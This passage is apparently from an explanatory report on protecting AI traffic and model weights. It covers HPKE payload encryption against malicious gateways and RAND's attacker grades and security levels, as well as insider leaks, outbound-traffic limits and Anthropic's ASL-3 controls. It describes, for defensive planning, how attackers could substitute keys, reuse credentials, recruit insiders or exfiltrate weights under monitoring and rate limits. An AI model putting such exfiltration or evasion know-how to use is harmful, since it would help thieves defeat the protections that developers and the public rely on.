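Payload encryption fails if an attacker can get the application to use the attacker's public key. A malicious gateway could present its own key as the provider's, decrypt and read each prompt, re-encrypt it with the provider's real key, and pass it on. The provider would receive a valid request. The gateway could do the same with the responses without either side noticing.

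Thomson and Wood therefore require the application to verify that the key is authentic, but leave the method to developers. The application can download the key over HTTPS directly from the provider, bypassing the gateway. But if the computer trusts an extra certificate authority or does not check certificates, the attacker can replace the key during the download. Building the key into the application avoids this problem, but then the provider has to update every application when it changes the key.

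Encrypted messaging apps also need a way to detect false public keys. WhatsApp publishes its users' public keys in a log that it can only add to, and Cloudflare checks that each new version of the log follows correctly from the last. A provider could publish its keys in the same way, which would make it harder to give one customer a false key without leaving evidence. An attestation can also contain the public key, which ties the key to an approved program.

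HPKE has limited forward secrecy, so the provider should replace its keys regularly and delete the old ones. If it does this once a month, a stolen key exposes at most a month of recorded requests and responses. An outsider with the key would also have to get past TLS to reach the encrypted payloads, or obtain them from the gateway or another machine where a TLS connection ends.

### Other costs

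HPKE does not prevent a gateway from sending the same encrypted request twice. The server can detect this by storing the temporary public key from each request, since a second request with the same key must be a copy. To avoid storing these keys forever, Thomson and Wood suggest that the application include the time in each request and that the server reject old ones. A server that receives 1,000 requests per second and accepts them for five minutes would need to remember 300,000 keys of 32 bytes each, which take up 9.6 MB. This is easy on one machine but harder when many machines have to share the list.

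Streaming is a bigger problem because Oblivious HTTP puts a single tag on the whole response. The application cannot check or display any of it until all of it arrives. A 500-word answer has about 670 tokens. At 43 tokens per second, roughly the speed in the CryptoTensors tests, the user would wait more than 15 seconds before seeing the first word.

A service can avoid the delay by encrypting each small group of tokens separately. It then has to number the pieces and mark the last one, or a gateway could drop the end of an answer unnoticed. Separate encryption also exposes the size of each piece, and observers have used this kind of pattern to guess the topic of encrypted conversations. A gateway can see these sizes more clearly than someone on the network, because it has removed TLS and can tell where each message begins and ends. Neither TLS nor HPKE hides the length of a message unless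 the application adds padding.

Payload encryption also prevents gateways from doing some work that customers want. A gateway that cannot read prompts cannot remove personal data from them, keep a readable record for auditors, or choose a model that suits the question. It also cannot block dangerous tool calls, so the customer's own machine has to block them after decryption.

An employer's inspection proxy also can no longer detect whether an employee, or malware on the employee's computer, is sending company secrets to an AI service. Thomson and Wood expect some organisations to disable Oblivious HTTP for this reason.

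If a relay hides customers' network addresses, the provider also cannot use them to find groups of fraudulent accounts, which is one way Anthropic says it identified companies that were distilling its model. The provider can still look for suspicious patterns in the decrypted prompts, unless it uses attested servers that prevent it from reading them.

Payload encryption is easiest to justify when the customer does not trust the gateway and either the prompts are confidential or an agent will act on the answers. If a company runs its own gateway to filter and log traffic, payload encryption would stop the gateway from reading the traffic it is meant to inspect.

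### Encrypting a model file in transit

When an inference server downloads a 140 GB model from a bucket, TLS 1.3 prevents anyone watching the network from reading the weights. An observer can still see roughly how much data passed, which suggests how many parameters the model has.

The ways around TLS also work on weight downloads. An inspection proxy or content delivery network that handles the download can copy the weights. If the server doesn't check certificates, an attacker can pose as the storage service, but stealing the weights also requires access to the real file. One way to get that access is to reuse the credential the server sends with its request.

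Client-side encryption already deals with these cases, because the file is still encrypted when TLS ends. Encrypting the 140 GB again with HPKE would add little. Server-side encryption does not help, because the storage service decrypts the file before sending it.

With client-side encryption, the server also has to receive the data key, which is only 32 bytes long. If the key service sends it through an intermediary using only TLS, the intermediary can read it, and anyone with both the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the model. HPKE is well suited to this small message. The key service can encrypt the data key for a temporary public key that the server has just generated, as in attested key release. If the server deletes the private key after use, someone who breaks in later cannot use it to decrypt a recording of the delivery.

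Most of the other drawbacks of payload encryption matter less for a model file than for a conversation. The owner controls both ends, so distributing keys is easier. Delay matters less because no user is waiting for a reply, and a storage system can deliver the weights without reading them. Owners who can run their own decryption step therefore have a stronger reason to add a second layer of encryption to their weights than most customers have to add one to their prompts.

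## Which attackers do these defences stop, and what else is needed?

Encryption and TLS don't stop theft by an employee or program that is allowed to use the readable weights, or by an intruder who has taken over such an employee's account. How much this matters depends on who is trying to steal the model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the main systematic assessment of which attackers these defences stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 from leading AI companies and the rest from government, the security industry and independent AI research, including two specialists in insider threats. The study lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and estimates how likely each of five grades of attacker is to succeed with each method.

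### Five grades of attacker

RAND defines each grade by the resources behind a single operation:

| Grade | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Organised criminals, corporate spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
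| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than the other attackers in their grade, but they already have access. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The experts scored each method from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for methods that involve storage, credentials, interception or insiders:

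| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a wrong setting | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flawed encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
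| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The imagined victim is an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of stealing the model.

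For every grade of attacker except the highest, exposed credentials are an easier route than interception. An amateur has a 40–60% chance of making progress with exposed credentials, but at most a 20% chance by eavesdropping. States do much better at eavesdropping because they can tap communications infrastructure. The hypothetical victim already encrypts weights that it sends over the internet, so the experts evidently did not expect encryption to keep states out. However, a wiretap might yield a password rather than the model itself.

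Attacks that exploit wrong settings score only 3, even when the attacker is one of the most capable states. This is because the score includes the chance that the victim has made a mistake the attacker can use, and the attacker's skill does not change that chance.

### The encryption required at each level

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five grades of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, should stop most attackers up to OC3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

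| Level | What it adds to the protection of the weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks, as far as practical |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption in storage, keys in a key management system, and no readable weights sent over public channels |
| SL3 | Few storage locations, separate machines for weights and keys, and restricted ways of using the weights |
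| SL4 | Confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Storage on an isolated network, or in special hardware that cannot output the weights |

Encryption at rest and in transit therefore belongs to the two lowest levels, and encryption in use to the fourth. SL2 also requires separate authentication for decryption keys, which default cloud encryption does not appear to provide.

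In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. SL4 remains difficult to achieve because attacks such as TEE.fail have defeated the physical protection of current processors.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The scores are rough summaries of opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks that the researchers turned into a single number. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

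Known attacks are a poor way to check these opinions. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its government experts said the public never learns of most state operations. The danger from states may therefore be greater than the public record suggests.

The estimates are also dated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did. In RAND's earlier experiment, people with AI assistance showed no statistically significant improvement and almost never solved the harder tasks. The change matters most for the lowest grades of attacker. For example, the 2024 study's estimate that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using a previously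 unknown software flaw may now be too low.

Some of the recommended deadlines look slow too. Under SL2, a company has 21 days to install security updates on the systems that run its services, and under SL3 it has seven days for critical updates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. If that figure is roughly right, an attacker could have most of a week to use a known flaw against a company that meets the SL3 deadline.

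RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the techniques behind a model rather than its weights, and identifies 44 methods of attack. Like a model's architecture, these techniques are harder to protect than weights.

### Leaks by people with access

Encryption would probably not have prevented the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model known as Miqu in January 2024, the two cases RAND cites of a developer losing control of a leading model. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers. In both cases, a recipient apparently passed the weights on.

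The recipients needed readable weights to run the models, so they would have had to remove any encryption. Meta and Mistral could have kept the weights and offered access through an API, or required recipients to run the models in a protected environment. Either would have limited the recipients' research, some of which involves examining or changing the weights.

RAND scores bribing or persuading employees at 4 for organised criminals. It says this works more often than people expect because attackers can hide who they are and invent a story that fits the employee's beliefs. For example, an attacker could pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching someone who thinks the company is too secretive. The employee might never learn that the weights went to a foreign government.

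An attacker who tampers with software that reads the weights, such as a debugging tool, can use it to copy them without anyone's consent. Attackers have already tampered with LiteLLM's gateway software.

### Controls on people and software

The usual first step is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires, as OpenAI does with AccessManager. This leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, but some accounts must still have access to the weights.

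At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make full copies of the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy. It also suggests that at least two people should approve any change to sensitive code. A thief would then have to recruit or deceive a second employee, or take over two accounts.

A company can also let researchers use the weights without being able to read them freely. RAND offers three ways of doing this:

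- Approved functions: the researcher's program sends data to the model and receives a result. For training, it can also receive the information it needs to work out adjustments.
- Limited output: the researcher runs any code on a secure server, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- An isolated room: the researcher works freely on machines with no outside connection, and guards prevent anyone from bringing in or removing storage devices.

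Approved functions need careful design. Even if a function returns only one weight per request, a thief could call it billions of times and collect the whole model.

For the secure server, RAND suggests a limit of 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying 1 TB would take about 285 years. It also suggests a looser limit that lets up to 50 researchers each take out 1 GB a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy 1 TB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. The quota therefore protects much better against one dishonest researcher than against someone who has broken into the system that manages the accounts.

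Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past these controls. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit, and automatic alerts for signs such as a sudden rise in outgoing data or large amounts of output that is not readable text. A company can also put a fake copy of the weights on a server and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the copy, since nobody should have a reason to. Many experts doubted that such traps work.

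Any of these controls might fail, so RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A limit on outgoing data uses the model's size against the thief. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

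8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

However, the thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the usual 16. Many large models also contain separate sections, called experts, some of which may be valuable without the rest. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

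| Amount stolen | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| 4-bit version, 250 GB | 3 minutes | 23 days |
| RAND's cautious assumption, 100 GB | 80 seconds | 9 days |

The limit only delays the theft, so the company still has to detect it before the transfer finishes. Nine days may be enough to notice a careless criminal, but a state's hackers may remain hidden for years. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that lets out no more than 5% of the model's size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief would need two years to copy a tenth of the model and 20 years to copy all of it.

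Such a strict limit is practical for a laboratory's central store, where most work can happen inside the protected area and large transfers out are rare. A commercial service has to copy the model to new servers whenever demand rises, and at 1 Mbit/s each copy would take three months. The company therefore has to allow fast transfers, which an intruder who can imitate the deployment system can also use. Client-side encryption reduces this danger because the company can send encrypted copies quickly and deliver the keys separately.

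The inference servers also have to send answers to users. If a 500-word answer takes 3 KB, a limit of 50 GB a year allows about 46,000 answers a day, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. The company could spread the work over many protected sites, each with its own limit. But an intruder who had broken into 20 sites could take a different 5% of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

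RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between a research store and a public service, although RAND does not break down the opinions this way.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the limits as preliminary. The company expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of its network.

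The limits are among more than 100 controls that Anthropic introduced for the standard. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks, slightly above Anthropic's own 5% minimum.

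ASL-3 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, on the grounds that the models it applies to would add little to such a state's ability to do harm.

ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic defines these as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for these employees, who are the best placed to copy a model, but doesn't secure the weights against them. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, including senior researchers, so the two standards are not equivalent despite their similar names.

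Anthropic has since changed its policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the 2026 version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry also protect against chief executives. The policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, but that does not mean Anthropic has reached it.

Outsiders can verify only part of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, some of which required audits. These audits check that a company has suitable controls and follows them, but they do not test whether a capable attacker could steal the weights. Anthropic also hired outside experts to examine the initial ASL-3 design. It says they made important suggestions but does not describe them. It was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls.

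Outside reviewers have examined other safety claims by Anthropic. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some unpublished material. METR's original review found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A similar review of weight security might also find gaps that certificates do not reveal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so by the time of the August 2026 report.

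Cloud hosting is a further weakness. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that store them. Anthropic promises protection against corporate spies, which the post takes to include spies at those companies. Anthropic requires its hosts to use equivalent controls, such as approval by several people and audit logs. These should help against a rogue employee of the host, but much less if the host's management wanted the weights. The post does not show that any host has tried to take them. An Anthropic security executive replied to the post, but the reply did not settle the matter for the post's author.

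In 2026, RAND could only guess that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at its lower levels.

### The case for stronger requirements, and the cost

A theft could harm many people besides the model's owner, so a company that considers only its own losses may spend too little on security. This is the main economic argument for imposing security requirements on companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks or help someone create a new pandemic, and that the most capable models may now rival some of the best-resourced hackers.

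If so, and if stolen models would strengthen a state's hacking, Anthropic's 2025 reason for leaving out the most capable states is weaker for newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of that report, notes that Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for hacking ability, but the reviewer considers hacking the biggest reason for the report's changes, including those to its appendix on weight security.

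RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years to put in place and to need help from national security agencies. A company that waits to start until it has trained a dangerous model may have to choose between running it with weak security and not using it.

The objection to strict security is that it slows research. Much of the software researchers use to debug models and study how they work reads the weights directly, so even SL3 would rule it out in its present form. This affects safety research as well as product development. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

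The requirements become much more demanding with each level. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, and SL4 for about 100 people. At SL4, the security team can also veto decisions about products and working conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting algorithmic insights at the top two levels could restrict remote work, travel and communication.

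Anthropic says its stricter review of code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, and that limiting outbound traffic taught it how data leaves its systems. It gives no measurements, and these controls are much milder than those at SL4. Still, its experience suggests that a company can begin with modest limits and tighten them. RAND generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, but advises companies that need a high level within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest to put in place.
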